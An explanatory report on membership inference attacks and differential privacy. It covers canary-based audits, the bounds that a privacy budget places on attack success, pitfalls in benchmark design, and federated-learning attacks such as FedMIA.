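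If the six hospitals used this defence on a pool of 20,000 patients, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be at most 0.105%, close to the 0.1% that guessing achieves. With 40,000 patients, the limit would fall to 0.1025%. Adding more patients would bring it as close to 0.1% as the hospitals liked, but the insurer would still learn the exposed patient's status every time. This defence cannot satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε unless δ is 1, because the guarantee must hold for every record.

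### The most exposed image in CIFAR-10

Aerni and colleagues then measured how unevenly an ordinary model leaks. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They gave the attacker 64 of the models as shadow models for LiRA, attacked the other 19,936, and summarised the same attack scores in two ways.

The population score uses a single threshold for each target model, set so that the attack wrongly flags at most 0.1% of that model's non-members. The average true positive rate (TPR) was about 4%. The individual scores use a separate threshold for each image, set so that the attack wrongly flags the image in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%, so the attacker could recognise it in almost every model trained on it, with about ten false alarms in the roughly 10,000 models trained without it.

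Luck cannot explain the result, because so many models contribute to each image's score. The most exposed images were mostly wrongly labelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model can predict such an image's given label only by memorising the image, so its confidence in that label changes sharply when the image is in the training data.

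### Canaries

Few evaluators can train 20,000 models. To measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for one record, they need well over 1,000 models trained without it, or they will see hardly any false positives. Aerni and colleagues propose a test that needs far fewer models. It uses canaries, which are records inserted to imitate the most exposed data. They train 64 models and put each of 500 canaries into the training sets of a random half of the models. They then attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models, and score only the guesses about canaries. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

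The result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 ordinary images, the TPR would be close to the population figure of 4%. The 500 most exposed real images give only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels come close to 99.9%, the TPR for the most exposed image.

Canaries should also have little effect on one another. If an evaluator inserted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become less unusual. Random wrong labels avoid this because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

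### Five defences and a better baseline

Aerni and colleagues used this test on five heuristic defences, which may make attacks fail but have no mathematical guarantee. They tuned each defence for privacy while requiring at least 88% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. They also adapted the attacks and canaries to each defence, because a method that protects one kind of unusual record may expose another.

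| Defence | How it works | Canaries used |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains less confident models and disguises their confidence values | Wrongly labelled images |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | Wrongly labelled images |
| SELENA | Trains the final model on each record using predictions from models that never saw it | Wrongly labelled images with a near-duplicate in the data |
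| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | Wrongly labelled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of the model without labels | Images from a different dataset |

Against HAMP, ordinary LiRA identified only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because it relies on the confidence values that HAMP disguises. But HAMP did not remove the leak, since an attack that checked only whether the model correctly classified 18 slightly altered copies of an image found almost three times as many members.

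One of SELENA's main steps provably reveals nothing about a record when tested on that record alone. But a wrongly labelled image can influence the predictions for a similar image, and the final model learns from those predictions. Attacks on wrongly labelled canaries had a TPR of 13.8% when the canaries were inserted on their own and 52.7% when half of the inserted images were near-duplicates of them.

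Across the defences, the TPR on canaries was between twice and more than 50 times the TPR on ordinary images. DFKD looked like the most private of the five in the population test but was the second-worst on canaries, with a TPR of 72.2%. Its synthetic images did not look like the private images, but they still carried information about the private images from the original model to the final one.

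Surprisingly, DP-SGD leaked less than heuristic defences of similar accuracy, even with privacy budgets too large to guarantee anything in practice. In the earlier evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined, no version of DP-SGD was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. For a fairer comparison, they used recent improvements to DP-SGD and reduced the noise until the models were at least as accurate as most of the defences. One version, tuned to reach at least 88% accuracy, had an ε above 3,000, and another, with 91% accuracy, had an ε above 100 million. The heuristic defences with accuracy similar to the 91% version had TPRs at least 5.5 times as high. HAMP, the most private of the five on canaries, leaked ten times as much as the 88% version and was slightly less accurate.

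DP-SGD therefore leaked less than all five, but SELENA and DFKD were slightly more accurate than either version of DP-SGD, at 92–93%. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable protection either. They suspect that no method can protect records reasonably at that accuracy without extra public data, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

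DP-SGD probably succeeded partly because clipping limits how far any single image can pull the model at each step, even when there is too little noise for a useful guarantee. However, the experiment used only CIFAR-10, and the attacker of the DP-SGD models saw only the finished model. A client in federated learning also sees earlier versions, so these results do not show that a budget in the thousands would be safe in that setting.

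### Typical risk and individual risk

A canary score can greatly overstate the risk to a typical record. Most CIFAR-10 images are far less exposed than a mislabelled one, and a hospital's real records may be more or less exposed than any canary an evaluator invents. Aerni and colleagues agree that defences need not withstand the worst dataset imaginable, and argue for judging a defence by the most exposed record in a natural dataset, with canaries as a practical substitute.

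Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to real patients, rather than artificial records, in seven medical datasets. They trained 200 models per dataset, calculated an attack AUC for each record, and gave each patient the highest AUC among their records. Aggregate scores were close to those from random guessing, but every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients. In a dermatology dataset, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more under the smallest model, compared with about one in ten under the largest. Since these attacks target the finished model, federated training would not have prevented them.

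An average over all patients would also hide differences in risk between groups. In emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in their dataset as a whole.

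Individual scores can also mislead. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that evaluators usually draw all their training sets from one limited pool, so the models are more alike than if each had fresh data. This makes the two bell curves too narrow and the attack look too strong. If each model trains on half the pool, the variance from data sampling is only about half what it should be. Their simplest correction would lower a measured AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88, but it can overcorrect when much of the variation has other causes. Knolle and colleagues trained their models on random halves of the patients, so their count of highly exposed patients may be too high. The bias also affects averages, so it cannot by itself explain the contrast between 4% and 99.9%.

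Jälkö and colleagues also found that applying one threshold to all records can overstate average risk, because the actual FPR at that threshold varies widely from record to record. They propose rescaling each record's scores by its own OUT curve before combining them. They still agree with Aerni and colleagues that an average can hide the records most at risk.

Another objection is that the most exposed records change when a developer retrains the model. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. A developer therefore can't run the attack once, remove the images it flags and assume that the rest are safe. The attack's ranking of the images was much steadier, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. The objection also applies less to the 99.9%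 figure, because it describes an image that the attacker recognised in almost all of some 10,000 separately trained models.

The different scores answer different questions.

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy or AUC over all records | How well does the attacker do on average? |
| TPR at a low FPR over all records | What share of members can the attacker identify with few false accusations? |
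| TPR at a low FPR for one record | How reliably can the attacker identify this person? |
| TPR at a low FPR over canaries | How reliably could the attacker identify someone with a very unusual record? |

A developer who wants to know how many people are at risk needs a population score. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a TPR of 4% means the attacker correctly identifies about 1,000 of the 25,000 members and wrongly flags about 25 non-members. A patient deciding whether to contribute a record needs an individual score, and so does anyone comparing an attack with a privacy budget, because the differential privacy guarantee applies to every record. The near-chance accuracies that Tran and colleagues reported under differential privacy measure only the average risk, and they would look the same if the model had fully exposed one record in 10,000.

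## The limit a privacy budget sets on membership inference

The limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference, even against the most exposed record, follows from the definition in a few lines.

### From the definition to the limit

Take one patient, and let D be the hospitals' data with that patient's record and D′ the same data without it. Whatever attack the insurer uses, some trained models will lead to the answer "member" and others to "non-member". Let S be the set of models that lead to "member". Training on D produces a model in S with probability TPR, because the patient is then a member, and training on D′ does so with probability FPR. Applied to S, the definition of differential privacy becomes

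TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the models that lead to "non-member". This gives the mirror inequality

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two and solving for the advantage gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) derived the bound this way, from two inequalities that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath had proved. *Epsilon* (Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem that a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S.

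The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses S, so the limit applies to LiRA, white-box attacks and future attacks. Because both inequalities hold for each record, the limit also applies to average rates over many records, as long as the evaluator randomly chooses which records go into training.

When δ is close to zero, the highest possible balanced accuracy is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table also shows the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and the largest share of the insurer's accusations that can be correct if 1% of the candidates are members.

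| ε | Greatest balanced accuracy | Greatest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Greatest share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 3, an attacker who makes few false accusations can find at most one member in 50, even though the limit on balanced accuracy looks almost worthless. The last column follows from the first inequality. An accusation can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most e^ε, or about 20 at ε = 3. At ε = 10, none of the limits in the three columns offers any real protection.

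δ has almost no effect on balanced accuracy, but it matters at very low false-positive rates. An attack with no false positives can still have a TPR of up to δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and an FPR of 0.001%, the δ term is as large as the FPR.

Papers from before 2020 often use a weaker limit. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This also follows from the first inequality alone if δ is zero, because subtracting FPR from both sides gives TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR, and FPR is at most 1. At ε = 0.1 this bound allows a balanced accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 52.5% under the tighter limit. It reaches 1, the advantage of a perfect attack, at ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it rules out nothing at larger budgets. A later bound by Erlingsson and colleagues, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), stays below 1 but still allows an advantage of 0.63 at ε = 1, compared with 0.46 under the tighter limit. An attack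 may therefore fall far below a published limit only because that limit is loose.

The newer limit is the lowest that can be proved from ε alone, and proving a lower one requires knowing what kind of noise the trainer added. Suppose the hospitals answered the question "Is this patient in your data?" truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. This procedure, called randomised response, satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. At ε = 1 the answer is true 73.1% of the time, so an attacker who believes it is right exactly as often as the limit allows.

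### One release with Gaussian noise

DP-SGD adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise, which usually protects a record much better than randomised response with the same ε. Suppose the hospitals publish a single number, the count of their patients who carry a genetic variant, after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The insurer knows every record except that of one carrier, who may or may not be in the data. Subtracting the known carriers leaves a random number centred on 1 if the patient is a member and on 0 if not. The best rule is to answer "member" when the number is above ½, and its balanced accuracy is

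Φ(1 / (2σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The same calculation works for a long list of parameters. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) point out in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* that if no contribution to the sum is longer than 1, distinguishing the two cases is equivalent to distinguishing a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on 1. Clipping guarantees that no contribution is longer than 1 when length is measured in units of the clipping threshold.

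To compare this with the limit from ε, σ has to be converted into a budget. An exact formula in Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, gives the δ that goes with any ε for one such release:

δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

Setting δ to 10⁻⁶ gives these pairs of σ and ε.

| σ | ε | Greatest balanced accuracy with this noise | Limit from ε alone | Greatest TPR at 0.1% FPR with this noise | Limit from ε alone |
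|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 1 | 55% | 73% | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| 1.54 | 3 | 63% | 95% | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| 0.54 | 10 | 82% | 99.995% | 11% | 99.995% |

A balanced accuracy of 55% at ε = 1 may therefore be the best that any attack could achieve, even though it looks weak against the 73% limit, with only a fifth of the possible advantage over random guessing.

The two limits differ because ε with a tiny δ describes rare outputs. In the example with σ = 4.22, the published number has to exceed the known count by more than 18 to multiply the odds of membership by e (about 2.7), which happens about twice in 100,000 releases if the patient is a member. An excess of 5, which is far more common, multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. The evidence from an extreme output can be arbitrarily strong, so, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes, Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy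 differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε.

In an influential result, Jayaraman and Evans found a huge gap between the leakage that differential privacy permits and the leakage that known attacks could measure. Better attacks could narrow only the part of such a gap that comes from weak attacks. Another part can come from translating ε into an attack rate without using the shape of the noise.

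### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

Dong and colleagues proposed describing a privacy guarantee with a curve instead of a pair of numbers. For each false-positive rate α, their trade-off function f(α) gives the smallest false-negative rate (the share of members the attack misses, or 1 − TPR) that any attack can achieve. Plotting 1 − f(α) against α gives the ROC curve of the best possible attack. A higher f means more privacy, and f(α) = 1 − α means no attack can do better than guessing.

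An ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to the curve

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}

The second and third terms are straight lines, one for each of the two inequalities above. For Gaussian noise, the curve is smooth:

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if its own curve never falls below this one. Telling whether a record was in the data is then at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. For the single release above, μ is 1/σ. The greatest balanced accuracy an attack can achieve is Φ(μ/2).

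Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates at about 7%, which they describe as basically no privacy.

The Gaussian curve is useful for more than single releases, because the combined curve of many small private steps, such as those in DP-SGD, approaches it. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated the curve for a CIFAR-10 model trained in 2,000 steps with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1.57 matched it almost perfectly. At an FPR of 10%, no attack on that training procedure can have a TPR above 61%, whereas the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow more than 99.9%. With μ = 1.57, balanced accuracy can be at most 78%.

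Values of μ are also easier to compare than values of ε, which mean little unless δ is the same. Gomez and colleagues compare two procedures with Gaussian noise, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first is slightly more private, with a μ of 1.26 compared with 1.31 for the second, even though its ε is higher.

According to *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026), researchers are coming to accept Gaussian differential privacy as the state-of-the-art framework. But most machine-learning papers still report a single (ε, δ) pair, and a reader can't always recover the curve from it. Recovering the curve for DP-SGD requires the noise level, the number of steps and the share of records in each batch. Gomez and colleagues prove that if only one pair with δ above zero is known for a procedure, it may not satisfy Gaussian differential privacy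 for any μ, because it could fail completely with probability δ. Their rule of thumb is that the Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD well if the noise is at least twice the clipping threshold and training takes at least 400 steps.

A developer can also skip ε and choose the noise based on an acceptable attack rate. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced the noise needed for a given level of risk by up to half. In one test of text sentiment classification, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points.

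The choice of attack rate matters, however. Suppose the hospitals want to keep balanced accuracy below 73.1% for their single release. Deriving the noise from ε = 1 gives σ = 4.22, but calculating it directly from the accuracy limit shows that σ = 0.81 is enough. This reduction in noise raises the maximum TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.22% to 3.2%. Kulynych and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend setting a limit on the TPR at a low FPR instead of on accuracy.

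### Members and non-members from different populations

Sometimes an attack scores above the limit, which can't disprove the theorem but can show that the test or the training did not meet the theorem's conditions. One easily missed condition comes from the derivation, which compares the attacker's answers about the same record when it is in the data and when it is not. If the evaluator measures the TPR on one kind of person and the FPR on another, the inequalities don't connect the two rates.

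Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how common this error is in tests on large models trained on web data. Outsiders often can't tell exactly what such a model was trained on, so they collect probable members from old sources and non-members from newer or similar ones. Das and colleagues built "blind" attacks that use only the record, not the model. On all eight published test sets they examined, a blind attack beat the best reported attack that used the model. The table shows five of these test sets.

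| Test set | Score | Best reported attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% FPR, checking whether a text mentions any date from 2023 onwards gave a TPR of 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words appear in the text reached 94.7%. If the target model had been trained with ε = 1, leakage from the model could give an attack a TPR of at most about 13.6% at that FPR. The classifier would still have scored 94.7% without breaking the guarantee, because it never uses the model.

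Narrowing the time gap reduces the problem but does not remove it. The last test set in the table compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a text string linked to a conference deadline that month.

Matching members and non-members on average isn't enough either. The creators of LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, chose non-members that a classifier would find hard to distinguish from members. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested several newer text and image benchmarks with model-free baselines and found severe differences between the two groups in most of them. It judged LAION-MI mostly unaffected, but based that judgement on AUC. Das and colleagues instead looked for unusual text in the captions and measured the TPR at a low FPR, where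 a few distinctive members are enough to produce a high score.

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues deliberately produced the error on a model with a differential privacy guarantee. They trained a simple regression model with DP-SGD on artificial data and drew the non-members from a shifted distribution. The measured ROC curve rose above the limit set by ε and δ. After they corrected for the shift, it fell back below the limit.

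Their correction starts with a classifier that uses only the records, not the target model, to estimate the probability π that each record is a member. The evaluator then gives each non-member a weight of π / (1 − π), so that non-members that resemble members count more. In one test, they fine-tuned a small language model on the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, the same as when the non-members were unused titles from the Biden administration.

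The correction works only if each kind of member also has a reasonable chance of appearing among the non-members. When π is close to 1, a few non-members receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. On a set like WikiMIA, where simple word counts separate the groups almost perfectly, there may be too little overlap for the correction to work.

### Why federated learning invites this error

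Clients in federated learning often hold different kinds of data. If an evaluator uses one hospital's training records as members and another hospital's patients as non-members, the attack may only be distinguishing the two hospitals, by their laboratory equipment or their patients' ages.

Researchers often create such differences to make their experiments realistic. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), a paper on attacking federated models, divides the clients into as many groups as there are classes. Each record goes to the group for its own class with probability 0.5, and the other groups share the remaining probability equally. With ten equally common classes, half of a client's records belong to one class, which makes up a tenth of all records.

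This way of dividing data is fine in itself, but it would invalidate a test that used one client's records as members and random records from the whole dataset as non-members. An attacker who answered "member" for every record in the client's main class would have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 70% without using the model. With Gaussian noise at ε = 3, no attack that relied on a single release could exceed 63%.

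The evaluator can avoid the problem by setting aside a random part of each client's records before training and using them as the non-members for that client. A blind attack should then score at chance level, which the evaluator can check with little computation before running any attack on the model.

### Records that depend on one another

A model can also reveal what kind of people are in its training data. Humphries and colleagues studied a version of the membership game in which the training set comes from one of several hospitals, chosen at random, and non-members come from the others. The attacker knows what each hospital's patients are like, but without the model can only guess which hospital supplied the training set. Access to the model lets the attacker see which hospital's patients it fits best and label all similar patients as members.

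The usual limit does not apply to this game, because one patient's membership is evidence about everyone else in the data. Humphries and colleagues give the extreme case in which all n training records are identical. Changing one record then means changing them all, and the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε). With 1,000 such records, a very strict budget of 0.01 per record would allow as much leakage as a budget of 10.

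Their experiments used standard attacks that did not try to exploit these dependencies. The attacks were close to perfect at budgets of 1 and above on US census records split into clusters of similar people. They also trained models to predict income from data with different proportions of men and women. They deleted the gender field and drew half the non-members from each gender. Training only on women with ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about as much advantage as training on equal numbers of men and women without differential privacy. When most of the training records came from men, the advantage could fall below zero, because the model predicted women's incomes more accurately and the attack mistook women for members.

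Real differences between institutions had a similar effect. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, attacks had a significantly higher advantage when members came from one hospital and non-members from the other three than when both came from a mix of all four. Even with the hospitals mixed, the advantage slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Humphries and colleagues suspect this happened because they drew distinct records from a small pool, whereas the theorem assumes independent draws in which the same record can appear twice. The smallest of the four training sets had only 123 records.

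Humphries and colleagues argue that ignoring such dependencies underestimates the risk in practice. They also stress that differential privacy only limits the effect of one record, so the results do not reveal a flaw in it. A patient of the same hospital whose record was left out of training would probably receive the same "member" label. The attack is therefore poor evidence about the effect of including someone's record, although an insurer might still use what it reveals about the hospital's patients.

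Evaluators can keep the limit even when records depend on one another. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) defines membership relative to a larger parent dataset, whose records may be dependent. If the evaluator chooses the training records from that dataset at random, members and non-members share group traits, so those traits alone can't separate them.

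### The wrong unit or faulty code

A score can also exceed the limit when the attack targets a larger unit than the guarantee protects, such as a whole client instead of a single record. Suppose a patient has five records in the data, one per admission, each protected with ε = 1. The limit for an attack on the patient is roughly the one for ε = 5, which raises the highest possible balanced accuracy from 73.1% to 99.3%. With Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues show that μ grows in proportion to the number of records. For the release with σ = 4.22, five records would raise the limit from 55% to 72%. Accidental copies of one record have the same effect.

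Replacing one record with another can also count as two changes, a removal and an addition. If a paper calculates ε for adding or removing a record but tests the attack by replacing one, the limit may be as high as the limit for 2ε. At a reported ε of 1, it would be 88% instead of 73%.

Even if the populations and the unit are right, the training code may still contain a mistake. A programmer might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, which would give one unusual record far more influence than the noise can hide. Negoescu and colleagues note that error rates estimated from attacks can reveal such mistakes.

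The calculated ε may also not hold for the system that the developer actually ran. Standard accounting for DP-SGD often assumes that each participant joins each round independently at random, but Andrew and colleagues point out that real federated systems don't choose clients this way, because it is impractical.

In a small test, an attack can score above the limit by chance. With 100 members and 100 non-members, an attack whose true balanced accuracy is 52% will score above 55% about one time in five.

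The loss attack on MindChat, the counselling chatbot, reached an AUC of 0.7245 at ε = 1. This is just below 0.731, the limit that ε alone sets for both AUC and balanced accuracy. But if the noise was Gaussian and the guarantee covered each dialogue, the AUC should not have exceeded about 0.57. The attack worked almost as well with the noise as without it, so it may be detecting a difference between the two sets of dialogues instead of membership. A mismatch in the unit of privacy, or an error in the noise or the accounting, could also explain the score. A blind attack on the same dialogues would help distinguish these explanations.

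## What the budget covers in federated training

In federated learning, "ε = 5" is an incomplete description of a privacy guarantee. Its meaning depends on four further facts:

- whether the guarantee protects one record or everything a client contributes
- whether each client adds the noise or the server does
- which observers the guarantee covers: the server, the other clients, or only users of the finished model
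- whether the number applies to one round or to all of training

A privacy budget of 5 could limit what anyone learns about a whole hospital, or only what outsiders learn about a single record, depending on how much data the guarantee covers and whom it protects against.

### One record or one client

Suppose a small clinic with 50 patient records joins the six hospitals and trains with a record-level budget of 1 and a δ of zero. As with a patient who has several records, the budgets add up, so the clinic as a whole has a budget of 50. The permitted factor is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection. If δ is above zero, it also grows, by a factor of up to 50 · e⁴⁹. Starting from 10⁻⁵, δ passes 1 long before the fiftieth record, and the guarantee then no longer rules anything out.

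The factor of 50 is a worst case, in which every record pushes the model in the same direction. The effects of real records partly cancel out, so the clinic's influence is usually smaller, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

A client-level budget also protects the client's individual records. If the guarantee covers replacing a client's data with any other data, a client-level budget of 5 is also a budget of at most 5 for each record. If it covers only adding or removing a client, the budget for each record may be 10, because changing one record then counts as removing the client and adding it back with the changed record.

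A privacy budget can cover a single record or a whole client, and neither always corresponds to one person. A patient with records at two hospitals has data at two clients, and a budget of 5 at each can add up to 10 for that patient. When the clients are phones, each usually corresponds to one person, so client-level privacy fits well. When they are hospitals, client-level privacy hides each hospital's entire dataset, which is far more than protecting any one patient requires, and the extra noise reduces the model's accuracy.

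### Who adds the noise, and whom it protects against

With central noise, the server shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, combines the updates and adds noise to the result. This can give client-level privacy, but clients have to trust the server to add the noise and to handle their updates, which it receives without noise.

Researchers use the name "local differential privacy" for at least two methods. Naseri and colleagues had each client train with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients. In the experiments in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), clients instead added noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image or text, before computing any gradient. Both methods protect small units of data instead of whole clients, but the same ε can affect an attack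 very differently under the two methods.

The observers see different things, and the two places for noise protect against different observers.

| Observer | What the observer sees | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update in every round | Covered | Not covered |
| Another client | The shared model in every round, and its own updates | Covered | Covered |
| User of the finished model | The last model | Covered | Covered |

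A client can subtract its own update from the average to see what the others contributed. If only two clients take part, as in the training of MindChat, the remainder is the other client's update, including any noise in it.

Central noise remains popular because it reduces accuracy less than local noise does. Suppose 100 clients want client-level protection. If each client adds noise to its own update, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 10, because independent errors partly cancel. If a trusted server instead adds the same amount of noise once, to the sum of the updates, averaging reduces it by a factor of 100. Local noise therefore leaves ten times as much noise in the model.

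Secure aggregation is a partial solution. It uses cryptography to let the server learn only the combined update, but it adds no noise, so the combined update can still leak information. It also slows training, and Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which a dishonest server can bypass it and recover one client's update.

### One round or all of training

Under basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, the budgets of all rounds add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 100. A paper that reports the budget for one round in this example gives an ε 100 times smaller than that total, which can make the protection look stricter.

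Tighter accounting gives a total ε far below 100. The earlier example of a single release with Gaussian noise, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, has a μ of 1/4.22, or 0.237. Dong and colleagues proved that μ grows with the square root of the number of such releases, so 100 of them have a μ of 2.37, which corresponds to an ε of about 13.5 at the same δ. The 100 releases still raise the highest balanced accuracy a membership attack could reach from 55% to 88%. To keep the total at ε = 1, the trainer would have to add ten times as much noise in each round.

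The total can be lower still if the server picks a random subset of clients each round, since any one client is then absent from most rounds. This reduction does not apply against observers who know which clients took part, normally including the server.

A hospital can instead add noise to its records once and train only on the noisy copies. Later rounds then use no more of the privacy budget, because further processing of the copies cannot weaken the protection. If the hospital draws fresh noise for the same records each round, the budgets add up across rounds.

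In Naseri and colleagues' method, the server keeps a running total of the privacy budget spent and stops training once the total passes a limit. They compared this with an earlier defence called "weak differential privacy", which adds a little noise each round without accounting for previous rounds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, weak differential privacy reduced the accuracy of a client's attack only from 75% to 71%, but also lowered the model's own accuracy from 82% to 76%.

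### Attacks that alter the model

An attacker in federated training can watch the model over many rounds and also interfere with it. An attacking client can send updates that affect the shared model, and an attacking server can decide what each client receives.

Nasr and colleagues designed attacks that use this power. In one, gradient ascent, the attacker changes the model to raise its loss on the record in question, the reverse of normal training, then waits for the other participants to train. If one of them holds the record, its training pushes the loss sharply back down; otherwise, nothing in their training specifically reverses the change.

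Suppose the insurer controls one of the six hospitals and raises the model's loss on a patient's record from 0.2 to 1.5. If the loss falls to 0.4 after the next round, another hospital probably trained on that record; if it falls only to 1.4, probably none did. An attacking client learns only that some other client has the record, whereas an attacking server can target one client and inspect its reply.

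The server can also isolate a client by sending back the client's own model instead of the shared one. The client then continues training without the other clients' influence, so its model retains more about its own records. The server's strongest active attack combines isolation with gradient ascent.

Naseri and colleagues measured how much these powers help without a defence. With four clients training on CIFAR-100, an attacker that only watched was right 73% of the time as a client and 84% as the server. Gradient ascent raised the client's accuracy to 75%, and the combined attack raised the server's to 91%. In this test, seeing individual updates helped the attacker more than altering the model did.

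### FedMIA

A server can follow the training protocol and still run a strong attack. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that trains the model correctly but keeps every update. The attack resembles the offline version of LiRA, which compares a model with others trained without the target record. FedMIA does not need to train those extra models, because the other clients' updates serve as examples of training without the record.

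To test whether one hospital trained on a patient's record, the server works as follows.

1. In each round, it computes the gradient of the shared model on the record. It then measures how closely each hospital's update points in the same direction, using cosine similarity. Training on the record tends to make the two more similar.
2. It fits a bell curve to the similarities of the other hospitals, after discarding any that are unusually high in case another hospital holds the record.
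3. It calculates the share of this curve that lies below the target hospital's similarity.
4. It averages that share over all rounds and answers "member" if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose in one round the other hospitals' similarities have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the target hospital's is 0.05. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a share of 0.93. One such result is weak evidence, since about 7% of non-members would score as high. But a non-member's shares should average about 0.5 over many rounds, so repeated shares of 0.9 for the same hospital are stronger evidence.

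Step 2 discards any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. In the standard test, which has ten clients, this rule can never remove anything, because none of nine values can lie more than √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations above their mean. This probably matters little, since if another client holds the record, its high similarity shifts and widens the curve, which makes a false accusation against the target client less likely.

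On CIFAR-100, with ten clients and 300 rounds, FedMIA identified 67.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The best earlier attack in the comparison identified 54.7%, and a simple loss attack identified 0.2%. On photographs of skin diseases, with a different network, FedMIA had an AUC of only 0.62 but identified 31.8% of members at the same FPR, so AUC, an average measure, again understated the risk.

The attack generally became stronger as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of clients from 2 to 20. More clients mean more updates to compare, and the server still sees each update separately. The attack also improved when clients held different mixes of classes, though this is partly because a record's class is then a clue to which client holds it.

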